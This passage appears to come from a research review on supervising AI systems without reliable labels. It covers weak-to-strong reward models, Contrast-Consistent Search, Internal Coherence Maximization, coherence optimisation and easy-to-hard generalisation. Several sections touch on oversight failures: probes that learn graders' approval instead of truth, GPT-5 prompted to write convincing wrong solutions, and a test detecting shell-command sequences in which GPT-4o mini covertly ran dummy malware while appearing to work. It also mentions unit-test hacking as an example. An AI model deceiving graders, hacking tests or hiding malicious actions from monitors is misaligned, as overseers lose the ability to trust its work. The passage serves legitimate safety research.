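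Anchoring had a negative AOG in one of the 24 pairings. The Qwen student trained on HelpSteer3 scored 56.82% on Anthropic Helpful, 2.61 points below its supervisor. Changing the anchoring strength or layer didn't fix this. The ceiling, which learned from HelpSteer3's original labels, also scored below the supervisor, at 58.40%, so errors in the weak labels can't be the whole cause.

Staying close to the pretrained model helps only if that model's representations suit the task, and Clymer and colleagues' results suggest they may not always. If pretraining makes a helpful, agreeable manner more salient than instruction-following, anchoring could preserve that bias too. None of Le and colleagues' six datasets tests for this kind of misgeneralisation as GENIES does, so their measures might not detect it.

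In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) used ten reward models to score every possible one-word answer to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. Models built on Llama tended to give higher scores to words about individual achievement and freedom, while those built on Google's Gemma gave higher scores to words about love and relationships. The difference appeared even when both kinds of model were trained the same way on the same preference data.

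In Christian and colleagues' own training runs, it took roughly 100,000 comparisons to offset most of this difference. But the difference remained large in two reward models from another group, even after more than 630,000 comparisons. That group had used a training method designed to keep the model's activations useful for generating text. Christian and colleagues say this method may have preserved the bias, but that more targeted experiments are needed. Representation anchoring is a different method with a similar risk.

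### Wrong generalisation or different standards?

A reward model may do worse on a second dataset because it learned a wrong rule, or because it learned exactly what the first group of annotators wanted and the second group wanted something else. If the two groups would agree on 75% of the comparisons in the second dataset, a model that reproduced the first group's judgements perfectly would score 75% there, and better generalisation could not raise its score.

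Le and colleagues measure how much of the drop is due to weak labels by comparing three models on the target dataset: the student, a strong model trained on the source dataset's original labels, and a strong model trained on the target dataset itself. For the plainly trained Llama student that moved from HelpSteer3 to Anthropic Helpful, the three scores were 54.42%, 60.98% and 72.64%. Of the total gap of 18.22 points, 6.56 came from using weak labels, and the other 11.66 would have remained with the original labels.

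Averaged over all 24 pairings, plainly trained students were 6.37 points behind models trained on the target dataset. Weak labels accounted for 1.15 points of this gap and the change of dataset for 5.22, so copying the supervisor's errors was a fairly small part of the problem in this experiment. Anchoring reduced the part due to weak labels to 0.23 points. The 5.22 points due to the change of dataset could come from wrong rules learned from good labels, from different standards, or from both. Le and colleagues acknowledge that their datasets differ in prompts, style and annotation policy all at once, so they can't separate these causes.

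*Feedback Forensics* (2025) compares the traits that several preference datasets reward and provides good evidence that their standards differ. Annotators for two of the datasets, MultiPref and PRISM, favoured more polite responses. General data from a chatbot arena showed almost no preference for politeness and little preference for less harmful responses.

Preference labels also depend on how the question is asked. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) reports that about 60% of the preferences in its data could differ depending on whether annotators rated each response separately or compared two directly. People judged two responses equal 41% of the time with ratings and 31% with direct comparisons. Anthropic's datasets use direct comparisons and UltraFeedback uses separate evaluations of several qualities, so their labels might disagree even if the same people had produced both.

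Some labels may not reflect a stable standard. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the most inconsistent annotators from preference data and found that the majority verdict on harm changed for 18.6% of prompts. A reward model whose output differs from such labels is not necessarily wrong.

Different standards can't explain every result, though. A Llama model trained on RAIL's original labels scored 96.48% on PKU-SafeRLHF, while the same model trained on PKU-SafeRLHF scored only 89.28%. Since the RAIL-trained model agreed with the PKU annotators in nearly every case, the two datasets' standards must be close, at least on the comparisons in the test set. The weaker result of the model trained on PKU-SafeRLHF needs some other explanation.

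GENIES largely avoids the ambiguity because most of its questions pair a clearly good response with a clearly bad one. A model that accepts the answer in capitals has made an error under any reading of the instruction. However, its test cases are artificial, while Le and colleagues use comparisons that developers train on. A more direct check for real datasets is to have both groups of annotators judge the same replies. If HelpSteer3's annotators marked a few hundred of Anthropic's comparisons and disagreed with the existing labels about as often as the Qwen ceiling model's predictions did, different standards would be a plausible explanation for the model's 58.40% score. If they agreed with nearly all of the labels, the model would have learned the wrong rule from correct answers.

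## Labels built from a model's own consistency

Every student model described so far learned from somebody's labels, so it could also learn that labeller's mistakes. Some researchers have tried to do without the labeller by relying on the fact that true statements never contradict one another. Suppose a diner says that the bill was $40, that four people split it equally and that each paid $12. We can tell without seeing the receipt that at least one of these claims is false. If a model has learned a lot about a subject, the set of answers the model rates as most consistent might also be the correct set.

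Consistency alone doesn't always show which claim is wrong. A bill of $48 would make the diner's claims agree, but so would a bill of $60 with $15 each.

### Contrast-Consistent Search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, turned this idea into a method called Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS). They write each yes-or-no question twice, once with each answer, as in "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", so exactly one of the two texts is true. They run both through a language model and record its activations.

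The activations differ partly because one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". To remove this difference, the researchers subtract the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts. They then train a linear probe to turn each result into a probability that the text is true. If *p*⁺ is the probability for the "Yes" text and *p*⁻ the probability for the "No" text, training minimises

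$$L = \big[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\big]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2,$$

averaged over all the questions. The consistency term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The confidence term is zero when the probe rules out one of the texts completely.

| *p*⁺ | *p*⁻ | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 1.13 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
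| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The loss needs both terms because a probe could perfectly satisfy the consistency term alone by giving every text a probability of 0.5, and the confidence term alone by labelling every text false.

The loss doesn't determine which of the probe's outputs means "true", because a probe that gives 1 to every true text and 0 to every false one has a loss of zero, and so does a probe that does the reverse. Burns, Ye and colleagues scored both readings against the correct answers and reported the higher accuracy. They also describe a way to choose between the readings without labels, using statements joined by "and", but they didn't use it for their reported scores.

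*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* tested contrast-consistent search (CCS) on six models and ten datasets. It left one model out of the averages because that model had already trained on nine of the ten datasets. For the other five, CCS had an average accuracy of 71.2%. The models' own answers averaged 67.2%, after an adjustment that made half of them "yes", and a probe trained on correct labels averaged 83.7%.

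The researchers also tried to mislead the models by starting each prompt with wrongly answered questions. Most models were hardly affected, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS's accuracy on the same model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. UnifiedQA may therefore have represented the truth while giving false answers. However, the researchers note that correctly answered questions had a similar effect, so the unfamiliar format may have caused the drop.

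A simpler method did almost as well without the consistency loss, averaging 70.1%. It takes the difference between each pair of activations and finds the first principal component, the direction along which these differences vary most. This result suggests that CCS mostly finds whatever feature varies most between the paired texts. In these datasets, that feature was often whether the answer was correct.

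### Other features with a perfect loss

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, prove that the loss can't single out truth. For any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it has an even number of letters, let *h* be 1 if the question has the property and 0 if it doesn't. Setting *p*⁺ = *h* and *p*⁻ = 1 − *h* gives zero loss, because the two probabilities always add up to 1 and one of them is zero.

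Like truth, a hurried grader's verdict on a solution is either yes or no, so a probe that predicts the verdict satisfies the loss as well as one that predicts the truth. The human simulator of the diamond story therefore passes the test.

The proof shows that such probes exist, but not that they can be linear or that training will find them. To test this in practice, Farquhar and colleagues added a random opinion to each of a set of film reviews, either "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative". The prompt described Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies. They applied CCS and two simpler methods to the activations of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. All three predicted Alice's opinion accurately but failed to predict whether the review was positive. A probe trained on correct labels still predicted this well, so the activations contained the right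 answer.

The researchers point out that the probes might have detected only whether the word "positive" or "negative" in Alice's opinion matched the word at the end of the text, not what Alice believed. In a less artificial version, the prompt showed Alice naming the topics of texts correctly unless the topic was a company, which she always got wrong. Nearly half of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting values, gave Alice's wrong answers about companies. The simpler methods mostly gave the correct answers.

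Farquhar and colleagues expect stricter consistency conditions to face the same problem, because predicting internet text requires a model to represent many people's beliefs, which can also be consistent. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that CCS assumes knowledge will be the most salient feature left once the difference between "Yes" and "No" is removed.

### Internal Coherence Maximization

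Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), the method in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025), adds the stronger requirement that labels make one another predictable as well as avoid contradictions. It uses pretrained models' predictions instead of their activations.

To measure mutual predictability, they put all the labelled examples except one into the prompt and record the probability the model gives to the missing label. They repeat this for every example and add up the logarithms. If *D* is the set of examples *x<sub>i</sub>* with labels *y<sub>i</sub>*, the score is

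$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P\big(y_i \mid x_i,\ \text{all the other labelled examples}\big) - I(D),$$

where *I*(*D*) counts contradictions and α sets how much predictability matters relative to them. The contradictions are simple ones. Two different answers to the same mathematics problem can't both be right, and if reply A is better than reply B, then B can't be better than A.

Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four claims:

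1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

Unit tests are small programs that check whether code works, and hacking them means writing code that passes them without solving the problem. Claims 1 and 2 must have opposite labels, and so must claims 3 and 4. The probabilities below are invented to show how the score behaves when α is 50, the value Wen and colleagues start from. The formula counts each contradictory pair twice, once for each claim in the pair.

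| Labels for claims 1 to 4 | Probability of each label given the other three | Contradictions counted | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| False, True, False, True | 0.90 | 0 | −21.1 |
| True, False, True, False | 0.70 | 0 | −71.3 |
| True, False, False, True | 0.30 | 0 | −240.8 |
| True, True, True, True | 0.95 | 4 | −14.3 |

The labels in the third row follow no single idea, so they predict one another badly. The labels in the second row are consistent but reversed, as if "harmless" meant "harmful". CCS can't distinguish a labelling from its reverse, but ICM usually can, because the prompt contains the word "harmless", whose meaning the model learned in pretraining.

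The fourth row wins even though it contradicts itself, because a run of "True" labels makes another "True" easy to predict and the penalty is too small to offset this. Wen and colleagues found that maximising the score did leave many contradictions in practice, so their search also repairs them directly:

1. Give random labels to a few examples, typically eight, and repair any contradictions.
2. Pick another example, which may already have a label. Favour unlabelled examples that have a logical connection to labelled ones.
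3. Give it the label the model considers most likely in light of all the other labels.
4. If this creates a contradiction, try every consistent combination of labels for the two examples and choose the one with the best score.
5. Keep the change if it raises the overall score. If it lowers the score, keep it only with a certain probability, which shrinks as the search goes on.
6. Return to step 2.

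Step 5 lets the search escape from a poor early labelling. With the published settings, a change that lowers the score by 5 has a 61% chance of being kept at the first step and about a 2% chance after a thousand steps. The search needed an average of two to four steps per example. Starting from eight wrong labels reduced the final accuracy only moderately, because later steps could correct them.

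### How the labels performed

Wen and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama models on the labels. They used the 8-billion-parameter model for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and the 70-billion-parameter model for both TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, and Alpaca, a set of paired replies to compare. In another task, the model had to pick which of two blog posts a man had written. The table gives percentage accuracy.

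| Task | ICM labels | Ground-truth labels | Human labels | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K: is the solution correct? | 77.0 | 78.1 | – | 67.0 |
| TruthfulQA: is the answer true? | 90.9 | 92.0 | – | 63.0 |
| Alpaca: which reply is better? | 68.0 | – | 65.5 | 53.0 |
| Blog posts: which author is male? | 79.7 | 80.5 | – | – |

On three of the tasks, ICM scored within about a point of training on the correct answers. The blog-post task comes closest to a case where the model is better at the task than its labellers. Five people who tried it averaged only 60%, and prompting the model with their labels gave worse results than ICM.

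The answer keys differ in quality. For GSM8K, Claude 3.5 Sonnet helped decide which solutions had sound reasoning. For Alpaca, the "correct" answer was the majority vote of four people, while each human training label came from one person. On Alpaca, ICM therefore predicted a majority's preferences better than single annotators' labels did, but this doesn't show that it would avoid a mistake most people make.

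Wen and colleagues also found that ICM's labels worked better than equally accurate labels with random errors. In the linear-probe experiment from the weak-to-strong work, by contrast, random errors did less harm than a supervisor's systematic ones. The difference may be because ICM's errors come from the model itself, so training on them teaches it few mistakes it would not have made anyway. But this also means the training can't correct those errors.

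In their largest test, the researchers trained a reward model on 5,000 comparisons labelled by Claude 4 Sonnet's pretrained version, then used that reward model to train an assistant. On average, the assistant matched one trained with Anthropic's production-grade human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and code. A different reward model gave these scores, so they measure agreement with that model. On a standard test of the two reward models used in training, the one trained on human labels was more accurate on average than the one trained on Claude's labels.

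### Where it fails

Wen and colleagues designed a task to show where ICM fails. They imagined someone who likes poems about the sun, and made pairs of poems in which the better one always mentioned the sun. The instructions asked only which poem was better. ICM did no better than guessing, because the model doesn't already associate good poems with the sun. They conclude that the method can't elicit a concept that isn't already salient to the model, and that people would still need to check whether the model interprets an instruction as they meant it.

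The contradiction checks also matter more on some tasks than others. Without them, ICM nearly always gave every Alpaca comparison the same label, but it rarely did this on TruthfulQA.

Wen and colleagues present mutual predictability as an answer to Farquhar and colleagues' objection. Mutual predictability excludes arbitrary properties that the model can't infer from examples, but it doesn't exclude Alice's opinions. If every label matches what Alice thinks, a model that sees the other examples can easily predict the next label. Naming the task in the prompt may help the model to favour the intended concept, but the sun poems show that the prompt has to convey that concept. Canavan and colleagues later found that no method they tried, including one similar to ICM that uses less compute, worked reliably under harder conditions.

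### Coherence as regularisation

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, offer a theory of why such methods work. They define the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of its joint probability under a prior, which is usually a pretrained model. With questions in any order, this is

$$\log_2 P(a_1) + \log_2 P(a_2 \mid a_1) + \log_2 P(a_3 \mid a_1, a_2) + \dots$$

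Without the minus sign, the result is the number of bits needed to encode the answers using the prior. A set of answers is therefore coherent if it can be encoded in few bits.

In their example, a prior describes which sauces people choose for burgers and fries. Mayonnaise on both has a probability of 0.3. Each of four other combinations, such as mustard on the burger and ketchup on the fries, has a probability of 0.175. Mustard is more popular than mayonnaise on burgers (0.35 against 0.3), and ketchup is more popular than mayonnaise on fries by the same margin. But mayonnaise on both is the most coherent pair of answers, with a log probability of −1.74 bits against −2.51 for each of the other four.

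ICM's measure differs slightly because it predicts each answer from all the others instead of only the earlier ones. Suppose only 2% of people chose mayonnaise on both, and the other four combinations had a probability of 0.245 each. Mayonnaise on one would still predict mayonnaise on the other with certainty, so this pair would have the best possible mutual predictability but the lowest joint probability of the five. Mutual predictability can therefore favour a closed set of claims that support one another, even if the model considers the set as a whole very unlikely.

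The main guarantee concerns regularisation, which means penalising complicated answers so that a learner doesn't merely memorise its examples. Suppose trainers have correct labels for *N* questions, drawn at random from the full set, and that describing a complete set of answers takes *B* bits. Then with probability at least 1 − δ, for every possible set of answers,

$$|\text{accuracy on all questions} - \text{accuracy on the } N| \le \sqrt{\frac{2B + \log_2 e + \log_2(1/\delta)}{2N}}.$$

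With 1,000 labelled questions and δ = 0.05, a set of answers that takes 10 bits has an accuracy within 11 percentage points of its score on those questions. For a set that takes 100 bits, the margin is 32 points.

Qiu and colleagues also prove that a lower bound on worst-case accuracy is highest when the prior is as close as possible to the distribution that produced the correct answers. They argue that a pretrained model is the closest approximation available, since it has learned from the most data. They note that maximising a lower bound doesn't make a method the best in practice, and they have not compared their method with other kinds of regularisation.

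The bound holds only with correct labels for a random sample of the questions, and ICM uses none. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the pretrained model has in effect already absorbed labelled examples from its training text, so maximising coherence alone can be nearly equivalent to maximising it with labelled examples. They give a heuristic argument for this but state it as a conjecture.

### Why the guarantee is relative to the pretrained model

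In the theorem, an answer is correct if it matches the source of the data. A pretrained model approximates the source of its training text, which is mostly people writing what they believe. That source nearly matches a source of true answers on subjects where people are usually right. But the model may approximate the truth poorly where people share a misconception or nobody has written about the subject, and the theorem then gives no reason to prefer it.

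Qiu and colleagues discuss whether their method might settle on a coherent falsehood such as a conspiracy theory. They argue that the pretrained model was trained on too many facts for most such theories to score well. But they say this depends on the true set of answers being more coherent under the prior than a typical set drawn from it, which can't be checked directly without the true answers. If the condition fails, the search may settle on something coherent and false.

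One of their experiments shows how coherence can help. They asked GPT-5 for both honest solutions and convincing wrong ones to groups of about five related mathematics problems. When a much smaller model judged the solutions directly, it gave the deceptive ones higher probabilities. The honest ones scored higher when the researchers measured how much the solutions in a group helped to predict one another. However, GPT-5 was prompted to write the deceptive solutions, and a model that had learned a consistent wrong method might make errors that fit together well.

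In another experiment, Claude 3.5 Haiku repeatedly rewrote its answers to 12 scientific and 4 emotional questions, each time taking its other answers into account. After 2,048 rounds, it answered the scientific questions in the style of the emotional ones, describing photosynthesis as "a sacred invitation". The answers had become more alike without becoming better explanations. Qiu and colleagues say they chose this set-up because it showed the effect most clearly. They advise stopping the search when accuracy or readability starts to fall, which requires a way to measure them.

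### A high score without an answer key

A low coherence score is useful even without an answer key. If the labels contradict one another, some of them must be wrong, and if they predict one another badly, the model has probably not found a single concept behind them. A high score shows that the model has found such a concept, but not which one. Scattered mistakes tend to lower the score because they don't fit with the other labels, but systematic errors can leave it high because they fit with one another.

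In the earlier example of 1,000 research-level proofs, 300 contain errors that the graders would miss. One set of labels records whether each proof is correct, and another predicts the graders' verdicts. Each set follows a single concept, so a model that understood both concepts could predict any label in either set from the rest. The search would tend towards the concept that the pretrained model could infer more easily.

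The company could run the search several times, starting from different random labels. If two runs ended with different labellings that both scored well, the company would know that coherence alone does not determine the labels. If every run gave the same labels, it would know only that one concept dominates in this model. To find out whether that concept is correctness or the graders' approval, somebody would have to determine whether the proof is correct in some of the 300 cases where the two differ.

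## Stress tests: distracting features, lopsided data and unanswerable questions

If several sets of labels are equally coherent, a few correct answers might show which set to keep. People can't supply correct answers for research-level proofs, but they can for school exercises, and a model trained on the exercises might then judge the proofs correctly. Researchers call this easy-to-hard generalisation. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes it as one of two ways to train AI agents for research tasks that people struggle to supervise. The other is to break those tasks into pieces that people can check.

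Weak-to-strong training uses unreliable labels for the hard questions, while easy-to-hard training uses reliable labels for easier ones. Easy-to-hard training failed on Burns and colleagues' chess puzzles.

### Early evidence that easy labels are enough

Other tasks gave much better results. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, compared three versions of a model on hard test questions. One had seen only easy examples with answers, one had seen hard examples with answers, and one had seen no examples. They define the supervision gap recovered (SGR) as

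$$\text{SGR} = \frac{\text{easy} - \text{unsupervised}}{\text{hard} - \text{unsupervised}}.$$

If the model scores 50% with no examples, 58% with easy ones and 60% with hard ones, the SGR is 8/10, or 80%. Unlike the performance gap recovered, the SGR compares the trained model with the same model before training, so it is negative if the easy examples make the model worse.

In the main experiments, the model was Llama 2 70B and the examples were eight or ten solved questions placed in its prompt.

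| Dataset | Easy examples | Hard test questions | SGR, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC (school science) | Grades 3 to 5 | Grade 8 | 96% ± 10 |
| MMLU (science and mathematics) | High school | College | 97% ± 59 |
| StrategyQA (general knowledge) | Combine 1 or 2 facts | Combine 4 or 5 facts | 72% ± 93 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 2 or 3 steps | 6 to 11 steps | 79% ± 60 |

Hase and colleagues summarise these results as a recovery of 70% to 100%. Only the ARC figure is precise. The StrategyQA interval includes zero, so easy examples may have given no benefit there. The test sets were small, with 427 hard questions for StrategyQA and 333 for GSM8K.

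Recovery also fell as the gap in difficulty grew. On college science questions, it was 74% with 8th-grade examples and 57% with 3rd-grade examples.

Labelling easy examples may still be better than labelling hard ones, since hard labels cost more and contain more mistakes. When Hase and colleagues mislabelled 10% of the easy MMLU examples and 20% of the hard ones, models trained on the easy examples did better on hard questions than models trained on the hard examples. They varied only the rate of mistakes, so the experiment doesn't cover graders whose mistakes follow a pattern.

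They think a few easy examples elicit knowledge the model already has, perhaps by prompting it to answer according to what is true. They tried trivial questions in the same format to check whether the examples were only showing the model the answer format. Accuracy on hard questions still depended on how difficult the examples were, so format can't be the whole explanation. But they couldn't rule out that the model had seen the test questions during pretraining.

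A high SGR also doesn't show whether a model judges mathematics truthfully or predicts what its graders would say. Competent graders know the answers to college science questions, so either kind of model would do well on them. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not carry over to questions nobody can label reliably, such as unsolved scientific problems.

### Later results on harder questions

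Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) found in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* that the ability to judge solutions can transfer to hard problems even when the ability to produce them transfers less well. They trained reward models on competition mathematics from levels 1 to 3 of a five-level dataset, using labels for the individual steps of each solution, and used them to choose among solutions to problems from all five levels. A 34-billion-parameter model trained only on the easier levels reached 52.5% accuracy when a reward model helped to choose from 1,024 attempts. Taking the most common answer from 256 attempts gave at most 46.0%. The larger number of attempts may account for some of this difference, but using a reward model also gave better results on the hard problems when the number of attempts was the same.

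This kind of transfer may work unusually well for checking steps, because the solution to a hard problem can contain many steps that would also appear in the solution to an easy one.

The main challenge to the optimistic view comes from Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*. They measured difficulty by which questions language models get wrong, using published results from thousands of models. Their method, item response theory, comes from educational testing. It gives each model *j* an ability θ<sub>j</sub> and each question *i* a difficulty β<sub>i</sub>, chosen so that

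$$P(\text{model } j \text{ answers question } i \text{ correctly}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_j-\beta_i)}}$$

fits the results as well as possible. A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. If its ability is higher by 2, the chance is 88%.

Kordi and colleagues sorted each of six datasets into ten groups by difficulty, trained a model on one group at a time and tested it on the others. Improvements were largest on groups of similar difficulty and shrank as the gap in difficulty widened. When the gap was large, training sometimes made the model less accurate. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, training on the easiest group helped with the neighbouring groups, but performance dropped quickly from the sixth group upwards.

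They argue that earlier studies overestimated easy-to-hard generalisation because the questions that are hard for people differ from those that are hard for models. For instance, the rank correlation between their measure and the length of the correct answer ranged from 0.56 on one mathematics dataset to −0.28 on MMLU-Pro. A set of questions that people call hard may therefore include many that are easy for a model.

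The human measures still matter, because a company can label the questions its graders find easy and needs help with the ones they find hard. But it can't assume that the proofs its graders struggle with will be easy for the model. Kordi and colleagues also used a different training method. They adjusted all the weights of models that developers had already fine-tuned to follow instructions, which may have done damage that ten examples in a prompt would not.

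Other evidence suggests that the training method affects generalisation. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026), researchers trained Qwen models on small planning problems and tested them on larger ones. Every method helped except plain fine-tuning on example answers. Transferring a procedure to a different representation of the problem was harder than transferring it to a larger problem.

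*Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) reports that a model trained by reinforcement learning on the easiest of five levels of mathematics problems scored 52% on the hardest level, while a model trained on the hardest scored 94.5% on the easiest. Part of this gap is expected, because any competent model would score higher on the easiest level.

### A harder test for methods without hard labels

Canavan and colleagues identify three features of all these datasets that make the task easier than it might be in practice. The datasets rarely contain anything more salient to a model than the truth, they usually have similar numbers of true and false examples, and every question has a definite answer. The researchers built datasets without these advantages and used them to test easy-to-hard methods and methods that use no labels.

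Each method could use unlabelled examples of the hard task, labelled examples of a much easier task, and a language model with no training beyond pretraining. The models were Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, which had to judge each statement without writing out any reasoning.

| Method | What it learns from |
|---|---|
| Zero-shot prompting | Nothing beyond the question |
| Bootstrapped prompting | The model's own answers to the hard examples, revised over several rounds |
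| Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS) and first-principal-component probes | Activations on the unlabelled hard examples |
| Easy-to-hard probe | Labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger |
| Ceilings | Correct answers to the hard examples |

Bootstrapped prompting is a cheaper relative of Internal Coherence Maximization.

The researchers meant to use the correct answers only for scoring, but they also used them to make two choices. They read activations from the layer where CCS worked best on ordinary GSM8K, and, as in the original CCS study, they took whichever reading of each unsupervised probe scored better. Both choices favour the methods, so the failures are probably not due to an unfairly strict test.

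A probe trained on number comparisons may not be able to judge anything else. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that probes trained on the simplest facts were almost perfect on similar facts from the fourth layer of the network onwards. When the researchers added negation to the statements, probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC of about 0, meaning they ranked nearly every false statement above the true ones. Probes from the middle layers handled both kinds of statement, so good results on the simple facts were not enough to choose a layer. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) finds that models contain some directions that track truth across many subjects and others that track it in only one. A probe trained on a single subject could rely on either kind.

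### Distracting features

Farquhar and colleagues had already shown that consistency methods can follow a character's opinion instead of the truth. Canavan and colleagues extended the test to more methods and more natural data. In their first experiment, Llama 3.1 8B saw two solutions to a GSM8K problem, one right and one wrong, and had to pick the right one. They added one of three distractions to each problem:

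- A sentence reported that a professor had given the same answer as one of the solutions.
- One solution had extra or altered punctuation.
- One solution was in the past or future tense instead of the present.

They chose the favoured solution at random, so the distraction gave no information about which one was correct. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy when the prompt included the professor's opinion. Most stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy when the punctuation was altered, and within 2 points when the tense was altered.

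A 10-point loss can mean that the professor decided a large share of the answers. Suppose a judge is normally right 80% of the time, but picks the professor's answer on a share *s* of the problems. The professor is right half the time, so the judge's accuracy is

$$0.8(1-s) + 0.5s = 0.8 - 0.3s.$$

If its accuracy falls to 70%, *s* is one third. The loss would be greater with a professor who was wrong more than half the time, as the hurried graders are when a wrong solution is neat.

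The second experiment used LIAR, a collection of political statements from a fact-checking website. Each statement has one label for whether it is factually correct and another for its political leaning, and the two are uncorrelated. When the prompt asked about leaning, the answers matched the leaning labels better than the correctness labels, as they should. When the prompt asked whether the statement was correct, every method except one group of ensembles still matched the leaning labels better.

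An 8-billion-parameter model may not know whether many of these statements are true, so low factual accuracy alone would not be surprising. But ignorance would lead to guesses unrelated to leaning, whereas the answers from these methods tracked leaning even though the prompt was about truth.

A third dataset, of comments on news sites, gave a similar result. When the task was to identify sexually explicit comments, every method except bootstrapped prompting produced labels that matched the toxicity labels about as well as, or better than, they matched the labels for sexually explicit content.

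Canavan and colleagues suggest that the methods follow whichever feature is most salient to the model. Their explanation fits all three experiments, but they infer a feature's salience from how much it disrupts the methods. Without a separate measure of salience, developers can't use the explanation to predict which feature will cause problems.

### Lopsided data

A company looking for malicious code will have many harmless examples and few or no malicious ones. This imbalance should cause problems for CCS and the principal-component probes, because both subtract the average "Yes" and "No" activations to remove the effect of the final word. If every claim in the training set is correct, every "Yes" text is true and every "No" text is false, so subtracting the averages also removes the difference between true and false.

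The effect can be calculated in a simplified case. Suppose some direction in the activations is +1 for a true text and −1 for a false one, and a share *q* of the claims is correct. The average "Yes" text then has the value 2*q* − 1. After this is subtracted, the variance along the direction is

$$4q(1-q).$$

The variance is 1 when half the claims are correct and zero when all of them are. When 99% are correct, it is about 0.04, so almost any other difference between the texts could have a larger variance.

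The formula gives the same result when *q* and 1 − *q* are exchanged, so training only on incorrect claims should be as bad as training only on correct ones. On GSM8K, the CCS and principal-component probes did much worse with only correct solutions than with balanced data, as expected, but with only incorrect solutions they did about as well as with balanced data, or better.

Canavan and colleagues call this surprising and don't explain it. Solutions can be wrong to different degrees, so the activations for incorrect solutions may still vary along a direction related to correctness, while those for correct solutions may be more alike. Their experiment doesn't test this explanation.

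They also tried a more realistic task with sequences of ten shell commands, which are typed instructions to a computer's operating system. In the safe sequences, GPT-4o mini attempted an assigned task. In the malicious ones, it downloaded and ran a dummy malware file while appearing to do the task. Safe sequences made up 50%, 99% or 100% of the training set, and the test was to score safe sequences higher than malicious ones.

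With 99% or 100% safe training data, no method had an AUROC above 0.75 except the easy-to-hard probe on Llama 3.1 70B, which reached 0.87. That probe was trained only on easy number comparisons, so imbalance in the shell data could not affect it. It did not transfer well on the 8B model, where it scored 0.67, compared with 0.75 for CCS trained on balanced data.

A detector with an AUROC of 0.87 still makes many mistakes when attacks are rare. It might catch 80% of malicious sequences while wrongly flagging 20% of safe ones. If 10 of 1,000 sequences were malicious, it would catch 8 and raise 198 false alarms.

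A high score on this dataset could also partly reflect which model wrote the commands. A weaker model had written at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences but none in the malicious ones, because of how the researchers selected them. Other irrelevant features made the task harder. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026), a summary of the work on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, attributes the low scores on balanced data to salient features such as answer length.

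### Questions with no correct answer

Some questions are too ambiguous to have an answer, or too hard for the model. A useful method would score these in the middle of its range, so that people could distinguish those scores from confident verdicts. Canavan and colleagues tested this by mixing GSM8K solutions with political value judgements, such as the claim that the law should treat gun ownership as a fundamental part of personal liberty.

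They used the AUROC to measure how well each method ranked the mathematics solutions, and relative confidence to measure how decisive it was about mathematics compared with politics. Let *G* be the method's scores on mathematics and *P* its scores on the political claims, with averages μ<sub>G</sub> and μ<sub>P</sub>. Then

$$\text{relative confidence} = \frac{\tfrac12\mathrm{Var}(G)}{\tfrac12\mathrm{Var}(G)+\tfrac12\mathrm{Var}(P)+\tfrac14(\mu_G-\mu_P)^2}.$$

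The denominator is the variance of all the scores when half come from each subject. In the examples below, a method scores half the mathematics solutions +4 and the other half −4, so the variance of *G* is 16.

| Scores on political claims | Relative confidence | What the method has done |
|---|---|---|
| All 0 | 8/8 = 100% | Stayed neutral on politics |
| Half +4, half −4 | 8/16 = 50% | Been as decisive about politics as about mathematics |
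| All +8 | 8/24 = 33% | Separated politics from mathematics |

Relative confidence doesn't depend on whether the mathematics verdicts are right, so it is only useful together with the AUROC.

On Llama 3.1 70B, some methods had an AUROC above 0.8 on mathematics, but every unsupervised or easy-to-hard method had a relative confidence below 60%. If the two subjects had the same average score, this means the political scores were spread at least four-fifths as widely as the mathematics scores.

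CCS failed because it mostly separated mathematics from politics. Bootstrapped prompting judged mathematics well but ended up marking every politically liberal answer as correct, according to Canavan and colleagues. A supervised probe trained to score political claims at 0.5 did well, so the activations contained enough information to treat the two subjects differently. However, someone had to identify which questions had no answer in order to train that probe.

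Political claims are an imperfect substitute for hard research questions because value judgements have no correct answer, while a difficult proof is right or wrong even if the model can't tell which. Canavan and colleagues also acknowledge that the mixture is unrealistic, and that some methods could easily separate the two subjects by source because they differ so much.

### Two partial remedies

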